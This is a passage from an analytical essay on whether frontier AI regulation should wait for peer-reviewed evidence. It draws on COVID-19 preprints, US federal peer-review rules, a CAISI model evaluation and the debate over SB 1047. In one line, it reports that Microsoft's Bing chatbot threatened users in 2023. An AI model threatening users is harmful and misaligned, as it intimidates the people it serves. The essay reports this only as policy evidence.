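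Unreviewed work could be just as unreliable. In April, Desai and others posted a preprint in which Surgisphere's data appeared to show that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, cut the death rate from 18.6% to 0.7%. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* traces some of the drug's later popularity to this preprint. Surgisphere's data made both the preprint and a journal article unreliable, so letting outsiders check the data would have been a better test of both than peer review.

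### How far policy documents relied on preprints

These cases show that peer-reviewed papers can be unreliable and preprints can be reliable, but not how often either happens. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) found that scientists had released more than 19,000 papers on COVID-19 by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them unreviewed preprints. By the end of October there were over 125,000 papers, and the share of preprints had fallen to about 25% as journals caught up.

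Fraser and colleagues also collected 81 policy documents on COVID-19 from the WHO, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the British Parliament's science office, and found that 52 cited at least one preprint. Preprints typically made up less than a fifth of the references in those 52, well below their 42% share of research citations in US public comments on AI. This gap may be because officials are more cautious than the people trying to persuade them. Suh and Byrne compare the pandemic with the period after ChatGPT's release, but apparently only in academic papers.

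*Coevolution of Policy and Science During the Pandemic* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used the Overton index to study policy documents from the first months of 2020. It found that many drew substantially on recent, peer-reviewed and widely cited research. Education policymakers seem to have been slower to use new research. *COVID-19 education policy often relied on older research despite available new evidence* (Mahfouz, Capra and Mulgan, 2026) used a language model to match studies cited in policy documents with newer ones on similar subjects. It found that officials often continued to cite research from before the pandemic when similar studies from 2020 or later were already available. Some officials may have had good reason to prefer an established study, but this method cannot show whether they did.

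Preprints also saved less time in ordinary policy work than in emergencies. *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team*, which members of that team helped to write, covers 620 of the team's publications. Journals later published 56% of the team's reports and preprints, after an average of 202 days. Policy documents cited 43% of all 620 publications, after an average of 256 days. These averages cover different sets of papers, so the comparison is loose. Still, many of the officials who cited the team's work could probably have cited a reviewed version, unlike ministers who had to decide on a lockdown in March 2020.

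### What changed between preprint and journal

Officials who relied on preprints would often have been misled if peer review often overturned results. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of the journal versions. It found a major change to a conclusion in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. The new conclusion contradicted the old one in only one of the 184.

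Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, examined 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021. Journals had published 119 of them by October 2022, after a median wait of 186 days. More than half of the 119 differed substantially from the preprint, for example in the outcomes measured or the method of analysis. The numbers for the main result changed in 28%, though usually by very little. The conclusion about whether the treatment worked changed in only two trials. One changed from no benefit to benefit, and the other changed from benefit to no benefit after its authors found errors in their analysis.

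The 17.2% and 2% figures are compatible because Brierley and colleagues counted any distinct change to a main conclusion, while Bai and colleagues counted only reversals on whether a treatment helped. The lower figure may reassure an official who needs to know whether a drug works, but the higher one is more relevant to an official who plans to quote a specific claim from an abstract.

Both studies probably overstate the quality of preprints somewhat, because they leave out papers that no journal published. Brierley and colleagues studied papers that got through review within the first months of the pandemic, when only 4% of COVID-19 preprints had done so. In Bai and colleagues' study, trials with a low risk of bias reached a journal at about three times the rate of those with a high risk. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, however, found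 that published and unpublished trials were generally similar. An unchanged conclusion can also be wrong, since reviewers can miss the same flaw as the authors. The Surgisphere paper, for example, would have counted as a success on this measure if it had first appeared as a preprint.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Both fields move faster than journals, but officials had much less time to act during the pandemic. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that infections initially doubled every five days, whereas METR's time horizon takes about 3.6 months to double and SB 53 took most of a year to pass. Urgency is a better reason to use unreviewed evidence when officials are responding to an incident, such as the break-ins of summer 2026, than when a legislature is writing a law.

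Officials could also soon tell whether a pandemic forecast for the following month was wrong, because hospitals reported admissions and deaths every day. They cannot check forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control against past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. The most famous figure in Report 9 was similarly hard to check, because it described a future that governments then prevented. If regulation of AI works, people may likewise argue for years about whether the danger was real. More ordinary claims, such as how often AI helps criminals break into computers, do concern outcomes that officials can count.

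Doctors in the RECOVERY trial could find out whether dexamethasone worked by giving it to some patients and not others and counting deaths. Researchers can run comparable trials on some AI questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and biological threats, but the participants only answer questions or write plans, and the result may not apply to the next model. Researchers can't run a randomized trial of societies losing control of AI. AI testing also has no close equivalent to trial registries. Fletcher could spot the unplanned comparison in RECOVERY because the investigators had registered their plans, whereas readers of a system card usually can't tell which tests a developer planned or left out.

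Independent teams could study the virus because hospitals all over the world had patients and samples. When *The Lancet* published a false alarm, RECOVERY had separate data to test it against. Outsiders usually have no separate data on a developer's unreleased models, so in this respect a system card is closer to the Surgisphere paper than to RECOVERY. There is no sign that developers have invented results, but if one did, other researchers would have few ways to find out.

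Britain also had SAGE and its subgroups, which could combine several teams' estimates before advising ministers. The International AI Safety Report does some of this for AI, but it reviews research at intervals, while SAGE answered ministers' questions during the emergency. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models themselves. The comparison with COVID-19 therefore works best for AI claims that outsiders can test, such as whether a released model refuses dangerous requests. It gives little reason to trust or dismiss an unreviewed forecast of catastrophe.

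### Practices worth copying

Labelling a document's review status takes almost no effort. From March 2020, medRxiv and its sister server bioRxiv carried a banner warning that preprints were not conclusive and that the news media should not report them as established. Still, 28.7% of COVID-19 preprints on these servers appeared in at least one news story, compared with 1.0% of other preprints, according to a study by Fraser and colleagues. A label in a bill analysis might work better, because staff write the analysis for a few readers who are about to vote. The label would need to include the document's version and date and, given the Surgisphere case, whether anyone outside the organisation that produced the document has seen the data.

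Rapid review is also feasible. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* found that journals took a median of six days to accept COVID-19 papers early in the pandemic. But speed doesn't help if reviewers can't see what they need. FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data* reports that, after the retraction, *The Lancet* began to require a signed statement from every author that they had full access to the data. When a paper relies on large sets of real-world data, the journal also requires at least one reviewer who understands the dataset. A quick review of a developer's safety tests would need someone who knows how such tests work and has permission to read the logs. Singh and Ravinetto recommend that officials have the data behind an observational study checked before they halt a trial because of it, however prominent the journal.

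Living summaries, which researchers update as evidence arrives, can take into account changes to a preprint after an official has read it. The COVID-NMA project kept one for COVID-19 treatments that covered both preprints and journal articles. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* used the project's database to show that versions of the same study can report different evidence. A similar summary for AI risk could link each preprint to its later versions, published criticisms and attempts to repeat the work.

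## When do government rules require peer review of the science they use?

US federal agencies must arrange peer review of scientific information when they publish it as their official view and can expect it to substantially affect important policies or business decisions. Agencies largely decide for themselves which information meets that test. NIST, whose centre CAISI tests AI models for the government, has decided that none of its information does. Courts can strike down a regulation that rests on poor evidence, but they do not require peer review.

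Three federal rules address peer review of the science the government uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and regulation, supplies the details of the first rule and wrote the second.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Role of peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Information Quality Act (2000) and OMB's guidelines (2002) | Federal agencies, for information they give the public | Creates a presumption that information is objective |
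| OMB's peer review bulletin (2004) | Federal agencies, for scientific information they present as their official view | Compulsory before release if the information is "influential" |
| Executive Order 14303 (2025) | Federal employees who produce or use science, and contractors where practicable | One of nine standards for agencies' own science, and one factor in weighing other people's |

None of the three rules applies to Congress or state legislatures, so a witness's testimony, a senator's letter or a California bill analysis can cite work that hasn't been peer reviewed. NIST's guidelines also exclude information the agency gives Congress, such as officials' testimony, unless it releases the same information to the public.

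### The Information Quality Act

The act is one section of a spending law. Representative Jo Ann Emerson, a Missouri Republican, added it at the last moment, and Congress held no hearings or floor debate on it, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*. It required OMB to write guidelines on the quality of information that agencies release, and agencies to let people affected by a mistake ask for a correction.

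OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) generally allow an agency to presume that results are objective if they have passed formal, independent, external peer review, such as a journal's. Anyone seeking a correction can rebut the presumption with a persuasive case. OMB added that qualification after commenters pointed out, among other things, that peer review does not establish whether others could reproduce a result. The guidelines contain no presumption that unreviewed work is unreliable.

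The guidelines also treat an agency's own claims differently from other people's. They do not apply to a preprint that a company sends an agency in a public comment, unless the agency then distributes the preprint in a way that suggests the agency agrees with it. When NIST bases a product or policy on outside information, its own version of the guidelines requires the information to be "of known quality" and requires NIST to disclose the information's limitations, but it does not require peer review.

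For example, NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI links to OpenAI's study of biological threats. The guidelines don't cover that link, because they exclude links to other people's material. They would cover NIST's own sentence about the "minimal assistance" that language models gave, unless NIST counts the profile as a technical publication, which its guidelines also exclude.

### OMB's peer review bulletin

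OMB issued a firmer rule on 16 December 2004, after two drafts that drew 187 and 57 public comments. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* reports that some commenters thought OMB had not changed the first draft enough, while others thought the changes had badly weakened it.

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires agencies to have "influential scientific information" peer reviewed before they release it. The term covers information that an agency can reasonably determine will have "a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions". The agency can choose the form of review, from a few letters by specialists to a full panel, but must publish the reviewers' names and their report.

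Stricter rules apply to a "highly influential scientific assessment". An influential evaluation of a body of knowledge falls into this category if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it is of significant interest to several agencies. The agency's own scientists normally cannot review such an assessment. The agency must give reviewers enough information to understand the data and methods, and must answer their report in writing.

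OMB noted that journal reviewers often cannot see the underlying data or models, and that work published in a journal may still need further review. It also refused to count public comments as peer review, because the best-qualified specialists may not send any. Taking comments on draft AI guidance, as NIST often does, therefore does not meet the bulletin's requirement.

Several kinds of information are exempt, including some national security information, urgent health and safety findings, and routine statistics. Agency heads can also waive or postpone review for a compelling reason.

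### The bulletin applied to a CAISI evaluation

CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1 May 2026. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The evaluation is almost certainly scientific information, which the bulletin defines to include data, analyses and technical information from engineering. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. It estimated each model's ability with a statistical method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions.

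The evaluation also appears to be an official view. CAISI presented the findings as its own on NIST's website, without the disclaimer that government scientists use when they speak only for themselves. NIST could still argue that the evaluation is a research publication, which its guidelines exclude. The guidelines also exclude press releases, but that exclusion fits poorly because the page contains the full results and does not just announce them.

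It is much less certain whether the evaluation is influential. In its guidelines, updated in July 2026, NIST states that it does not produce influential scientific information and does not expect to, because it is not a regulator. It took the same position in 2019 (NIST, 2019) and on an archived page from 2013. The 2013 page predates the government's AI safety institute by a decade, so NIST adopted the position before it had any evaluations of this kind to classify.

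NIST's reason is also weak. OMB wrote in the bulletin that information can have a significant economic impact without being part of a regulation, such as when a government's description of a technology affects its commercial success. A company choosing between DeepSeek and an American model might well consult CAISI's figures.

NIST has a better argument under a 2019 OMB memorandum, which defines information used in federal policy decisions as influential if it is a "principal basis" for the decision, meaning officials would find it hard to reach the same decision without it. There is no clear sign that any decision has depended on the V4 Pro evaluation.

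CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek has attracted more political attention. The Commerce Secretary used it to argue against relying on foreign AI (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited it in a letter he copied to three cabinet secretaries and the director of the National Security Agency. Neither example shows that the evaluation changed an official's decision.

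If the V4 Pro evaluation is influential, the stricter rules might apply too. CAISI's way of measuring the gap in months is arguably novel, and the result is controversial because it contradicts the developer's. But a new test of one model may not count as an assessment of a body of knowledge, even though CAISI used results from 35 models to estimate the trend.

None of the exemptions clearly fits. The national security exemption applies where review would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness. Secrecy is a poor reason here because CAISI published its results. Promptness is a better one, since CAISI tested the model in April and released the results on May 1, and a review panel would probably have taken longer than that. The exemption for urgent health and safety findings is hard to apply to a comparison of coding and mathematics scores.

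CAISI did not report any peer review, but it did report some useful checks. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly. It also explained its statistical method and promised a fuller account. But outsiders could not repeat all the tests, because CAISI keeps PortBench, one of the benchmarks it built, private.

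So as long as NIST's classification stands, the bulletin probably did not require CAISI to get a review, but the classification is open to serious doubt. Some other agencies have made different choices. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency in the same department, asks its staff about every six months for plans to review influential information. OMB's *Information Policy* says that OMB listed one of its own guidance documents for peer review, so an agency can treat guidance as influential. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a regulator, has also reported that it has no influential information coming up.

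### Executive Order 14303

President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 May 2025, sets nine standards for the science that agencies conduct. The science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, based on hypotheses that evidence could disprove, "subject to unbiased peer review", accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

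Officials who use other people's research must follow a "weight of scientific evidence" approach. They have to consider each study's design, relevance, replicability, peer review and data, then combine the study with the other evidence. An official may therefore rely on a preprint, but should take its lack of peer review into account.

Two other provisions of the order could matter more for AI. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information where practicable, so CAISI would face pressure to release private benchmarks if NIST ever called its evaluations influential. Officials should also avoid relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. An agency that justified an AI rule by a small chance of catastrophe would need to explain why that scenario was pertinent. But agency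 heads alone decide whether the order applies to national security and homeland security work, which could include much of the government's work on AI risk.

The White House science office issued guidance on 23 June 2025 and gave agencies 60 days to report what they were doing, according to the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025). In the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), NIST promised to ensure that all its scientific outputs undergo unbiased peer review "as feasible". It planned to track measures such as the share of its peer-reviewed publications that come with full public data, but the measures it listed did not include the share of its outputs that undergo peer review. NIST also reported that it had recently streamlined many of its review processes.

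Supporters see the order as an answer to the many published findings that other scientists have failed to reproduce. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, called it "a sea-change in national policy" in CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, disputes the order's account of collapsing public trust. It notes that confidence in scientists was below its pre-pandemic level but had recently risen.

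Many scientists object more to who enforces the nine standards than to the standards themselves. Each agency must put a "senior appointee", a political appointee rather than a career scientist, in charge of investigating violations and correcting scientific information. Critics fear that an administration could use this power against findings it dislikes. The risk is real because the standards are so broad that almost any study falls short of at least one, and an appointee could choose which shortcomings to pursue.

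### What courts ask

Outsiders can do little to enforce these rules directly. Under their own terms, neither OMB's bulletin nor the executive order creates rights that anyone can enforce in court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce sued over government advice on sodium and the data behind it. A federal appeals court held that the Information Quality Act gives the public no legal right to accurate information.

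Regulations are easier to challenge, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about automatic seat belts and airbags, the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The same year, in a case on nuclear waste, the Court held that judges should defer most to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science.

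An agency can meet this standard with unreviewed evidence. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld changes to media ownership rules even though the data were poor on how the changes would affect women and minority owners. The Court held that agencies have no general duty to carry out or commission their own studies. An agency could similarly rely on a preprint about AI if it explained why the work was credible and what remained uncertain.

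The agency would also have to show the public its evidence and respond to any significant criticism. In a 2008 case about internet service over power lines, a federal appeals court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission because it had relied on staff studies but blacked out parts of them. An AI regulator would run a similar risk if it based a rule on a developer's confidential logs or a heavily redacted report. Public preprints carry less of this risk because critics can read and respond to them. These requirements would be hard to enforce against a CAISI evaluation, because courts generally review only final agency action with legal consequences.

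### Why the *Daubert* test does not apply

Regulators do not have to meet the test federal courts use for scientific experts, though people sometimes assume they do. The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Their experts had reanalysed earlier studies but had not published the reanalysis or submitted it for peer review.

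The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable. They can consider whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether other scientists generally accept it. The Court added that publication is not essential, since some sound ideas are too new or too specialised to have been published. When the case went back to the appeals court, it still rejected the families' experts, partly because they had done their research for the lawsuit and never had it peer reviewed.

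*Daubert* interprets the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in federal court. The judge screens experts partly because jurors may not be able to tell good science from bad. An agency writing a regulation has no jury, can employ its own specialists and works from a written record that anyone can add to. A court reviewing the regulation asks whether the agency's reasoning was sound, not whether each study would have been admissible at a trial. The *Daubert* test would apply if someone sued an AI company in federal court and called an expert who relied on a preprint, but the lack of peer review would be only one factor in the judge's decision.

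### Laws that do require peer-reviewed science

Congress can set stricter requirements for a particular field. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science" when it bases certain actions on science. There appears to be no comparable federal requirement for AI.

A company seeking EU approval for a pesticide ingredient must submit the relevant peer-reviewed literature from the previous ten years. For most other laws, a Regulatory Scrutiny Board inside the European Commission checks the Commission's impact assessment but does not require peer review of each source. The board rejected the first impact assessment for the AI Act in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. In Britain, the Treasury's *Aqua Book*, which is guidance rather than law, advises officials to check an analysis more thoroughly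 when more depends on it, and lists external peer review as one of the options.

Requiring peer-reviewed science is more practical for drinking water and pesticides than it would be for frontier AI. Toxicologists have studied many of the chemicals for decades, and unlike a developer's latest model, a chemical does not change between the experiment and the regulation.

### The EPA's transparency rule

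Experts disagree about whether strict rules on evidence improve regulation or mainly delay it. OMB acknowledged in its bulletin that peer review takes time and can postpone useful action, but that it can also lead to better policies and make lawsuits less likely.

The EPA tried a stricter rule during Trump's first term. It proposed the rule in 2018, received almost 600,000 public comments and published the final version on 6 January 2021. Under the rule, the agency would have given more weight to studies of how a pollutant's dose affects health if their underlying data were available for others to check. Supporters argued that the public should be able to verify the science behind costly regulations.

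Opponents answered that many of the best health studies use confidential medical records. Their main example was Harvard's Six Cities study, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1993 after peer review. It found higher death rates in American cities with more fine-particle pollution. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund, later arranged for independent researchers to reanalyse the confidential data, and they largely confirmed the result. Under its rule, the EPA could still have given such a study less weight unless the head of the agency granted an exemption.

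The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had put it into effect immediately by calling it an internal procedure, but on 27 January a federal judge in Montana found that it was a substantive rule and that the agency should have waited at least 30 days. On 1 February, he struck the rule down at the request of the EPA, which was by then under President Biden. No court decided whether the rule was good for science, and it was not in force long enough for anyone to measure its effects.

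The Six Cities case still weakens the argument that evidence is trustworthy only if everyone can see the data. The independent researchers provided a stronger check than journal reviewers usually can, without making patients' records public. OMB's bulletin names the Health Effects Institute as the kind of respected third party that an agency could commission instead of using ordinary peer review. A similar body for AI could examine developers' logs and private test questions if developers had to hand them over.

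## Should regulation of frontier AI wait for peer-reviewed proof?

Legislatures have good reason to want strong evidence before they ban or restrict frontier models, but little reason to insist that it be peer-reviewed. For less burdensome measures, such as requiring developers to publish their safety tests, a lack of evidence is often a reason to act. Prominent critics of early regulation have mostly asked for evidence in general, not for peer review. Two members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, citing a lack of evidence, have since backed strict federal rules.

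### The argument for waiting

Rules on frontier AI may delay useful products, drive research elsewhere or shut out small companies, and the public loses out whether or not the danger is real. A legislature should therefore impose them only on solid evidence. Many people who study AI risk work for developers or for groups that campaign about it, and officials often can't judge the methods themselves, so solid evidence means evidence that independent specialists have reviewed. Most of the evidence that frontier models could cause a catastrophe has not passed such a review, so legislatures should wait until it has.

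A fixed standard of evidence would also stop legislators from accepting weak studies only when the findings suit them.

### What the critics actually asked for

In December 2023, members of the House science committee complained in a letter to NIST that AI safety findings were often "self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from "revision in response to critiques by subject matter experts" (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). The second phrase is a fair description of peer review, and the complaint comes close to the argument that regulation should wait for it. But the members wanted NIST to choose its research partners carefully and award grants openly, and did not ask anyone to delay a law.

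In the summer of 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, cited a lack of evidence in arguing against SB 1047. The bill would have required outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Lofgren wrote to its author, Scott Wiener, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models and that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

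Lofgren's footnote for the first claim cites the arXiv copy of a paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues. NIST later cited the same paper for the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had found too little research to say how much risk open models add. That finding supports Lofgren's view that the evidence was thin, but it doesn't justify calling the risks "hypothetical", because a lack of research leaves the size of a risk unknown.

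Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law". They repeated, word for word, a sentence from the 2023 letter about disagreements within the field, but left out the complaint about expert critiques. They also cited another arXiv paper as evidence that rigorous analysis had "debunked" a report of surprising AI abilities. That paper, by Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that apparent leaps in ability can result from how researchers score a test, but it doesn't show that the abilities are absent.

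GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that eight California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, had also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED.

Some academics and investors took a similar position. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. After the veto, she said that governing AI well would "depend upon scientific evidence", according to Courthouse News. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator each gathered signatures against the bill from more than a hundred start-ups.

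*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects other statements of this kind. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Peer review would not resolve their objection, since reviewers can't supply the missing data.

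### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not mention peer review. He mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

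Newsom did not want to wait for proof of harm either. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. As examples of work "rooted in science and fact", he pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and to risk analyses by his own agencies. Such documents don't normally go through a journal, so a strict peer-review rule would have kept him from relying on them. The institute's misuse guidelines later cited dozens of preprints.

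Wiener denied that his bill lacked an empirical basis, replying in a California State Senate press release that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped to craft it. This was an appeal to authority, and a list of test results would have answered Newsom better.

### Does solid evidence have to be peer reviewed?

Costly rules should rest on solid evidence, but solid evidence is not the same as peer-reviewed evidence. Health officials, for example, often use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence for a treatment or policy. They start from the type of study and then adjust for problems such as bias, small samples and conflicting results, so a peer-reviewed paper can still get a low rating.

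*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts GRADE with the less mature methods available for AI, and describes conference review as giving only "some signal" of rigour. It also notes that the International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. The report's writers select sources for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Central banks also set interest rates partly on staff forecasts that no journal reviews before the decision.

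Supporters of waiting are largely right that the evidence of catastrophic AI risk has not been peer reviewed, as the papers that California's staff cited for SB 53 show. But much of the reassuring evidence has not been reviewed either, including the RAND and OpenAI studies on biological attacks. A legislature that excluded all unreviewed evidence would have no better basis for thinking the models safe.

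Waiting for journals would also leave legislators with results about older models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, found that preprints appeared much closer to the release of the models they tested than journal articles did. It adds that a quick preprint can still use a badly designed test or an old model. It recommends dated preprints and code for what current models can do, and journal articles for claims meant to last. A committee could follow the same division when choosing what to cite.

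### Demands for proof in the tobacco and ozone debates

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often demanded more proof as a way to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, during the debate over smoking, that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare his words with a similar sentence from members of Congress about SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

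The comparison with tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but not that Lofgren or Newsom did so. It is also weakened by the fact that the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that had already passed peer review, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. Researchers had been publishing studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer since 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused the disease in men.

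Protection of the ozone layer is a closer precedent. In 1974 two chemists predicted in *Nature* that gases used in spray cans would damage the layer. The United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Regulators had a reviewed account of the chemistry, but they acted before anyone had observed the worst of the damage. This precedent weakens the case for waiting for proof of harm, but it gives some support to people who want reviewed science.

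Casper and colleagues make the stronger point that developers may hold the best evidence and have reasons not to record or release it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers also routinely advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. A legislature that waits for developers' evidence may therefore wait indefinitely.

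### Why disclosure needs less proof than a ban

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to list ingredients on the label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce information.

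"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risk. Governments could, for example, register frontier models, require risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, protect whistleblowers and make companies report incidents. As of February 2025, by the paper's count, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 fully and five in part, while the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since added others through SB 53, including incident reports and whistleblower protections.

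An invented example shows how much the type of rule matters. Suppose that, without new rules, there is a 0.1% chance each year that a frontier model causes a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is then $100 million a year. A rule is worth having if

chance of disaster × share of that chance the rule removes × size of the loss > cost of the rule

| Invented figures | Disclosure duty | Ban on the most capable models |
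|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Share of the chance it removes | One-tenth | Half |
| Expected loss it prevents per year | $10 million | $50 million |
| Yearly chance of disaster at which it breaks even | 0.05% | 10% |

On these figures, the ban prevents more harm than the disclosure duty, but its benefits would cover its cost only if the yearly chance of disaster were 100 times the assumed 0.1%. On average, a one-year delay to the disclosure duty loses $5 million, while the same delay to the ban saves nearly $5 billion.

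Waiting could still be sensible if a study due within the year might change the decision. Suppose the study might find the danger negligible, and a disclosure law passed now would stay in force for ten years regardless. Waiting would give the legislature a chance to avoid nine years of pointless cost, or $45 million. That outweighs the $5 million only if the chance is greater than 11%. If legislators could easily repeal the law, they would gain nothing by waiting.

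Peer review of an existing study is probably less likely to overturn a decision than a new experiment, which might have an 11% chance of doing so. In the COVID-19 treatment trials, the conclusion about whether a treatment worked changed between preprint and journal in under 2% of cases. Nobody has measured the equivalent rate for AI risk, where studies are less standardised and reviewers might find more to correct. If the rate were similar, review alone would not justify delaying a cheap disclosure law by a year.

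The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the loss were $10 trillion, the ban would break even at a 0.1% chance instead of 10%. Two legislators who agree on the probability could therefore disagree about a ban because one is thinking of a cyberattack and the other of a global pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong here, because with a large enough loss, even a tiny probability that nobody can check would justify almost any rule.

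Critics and supporters of early regulation disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 others argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy". A ban is highly committal, but a duty to publish test results is much less so. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 had company ties the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Bommasani, Li and many of the same colleagues have since recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

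### When weak evidence does damage

Waiting has risks, but legislators who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, as Bengio and colleagues warn in their account of this evidence dilemma. The dilemma is most acute for a rule like a ban and less acute for one that is cheap, easy to repeal and likely to produce evidence.

Lofgren's best objection to SB 1047 was about the bill's remedy more than the danger of AI. The bill would have made developers follow guidance that NIST and industry had not yet written, and would have based liability on tests that nobody had standardised. Even perfect proof that a model could help someone build a weapon would not have supplied the missing guidance or standard tests. Lofgren and Eshoo also suggested federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons, which would be useful even if AI turned out to add little to the danger.

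Weakly supported rules may also protect large companies from competition. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that SB 1047 could cement the dominance of big AI developers, because start-ups rely on open models that those developers might stop releasing. Supporters answered that only a few large firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that those firms could then influence the regulatory process to protect their power.

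Some critics believe that developers exaggerate the danger for this reason. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team, argued in 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Some later events fit his theory. OpenAI called for national rules in September 2026, and a leading federal bill would stop states from adding their own requirements. But OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if developers want heavy regulation. Even a company with a motive to exaggerate may be right. A legislator who suspects exaggeration needs tests by someone with no stake in the result, because a journal article by the developer's own staff would not remove the suspicion.

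Lofgren also feared that distant risks would draw attention away from well-documented harms such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. Legislators have limited time, but in California the two did not obviously compete. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

### Who changed position

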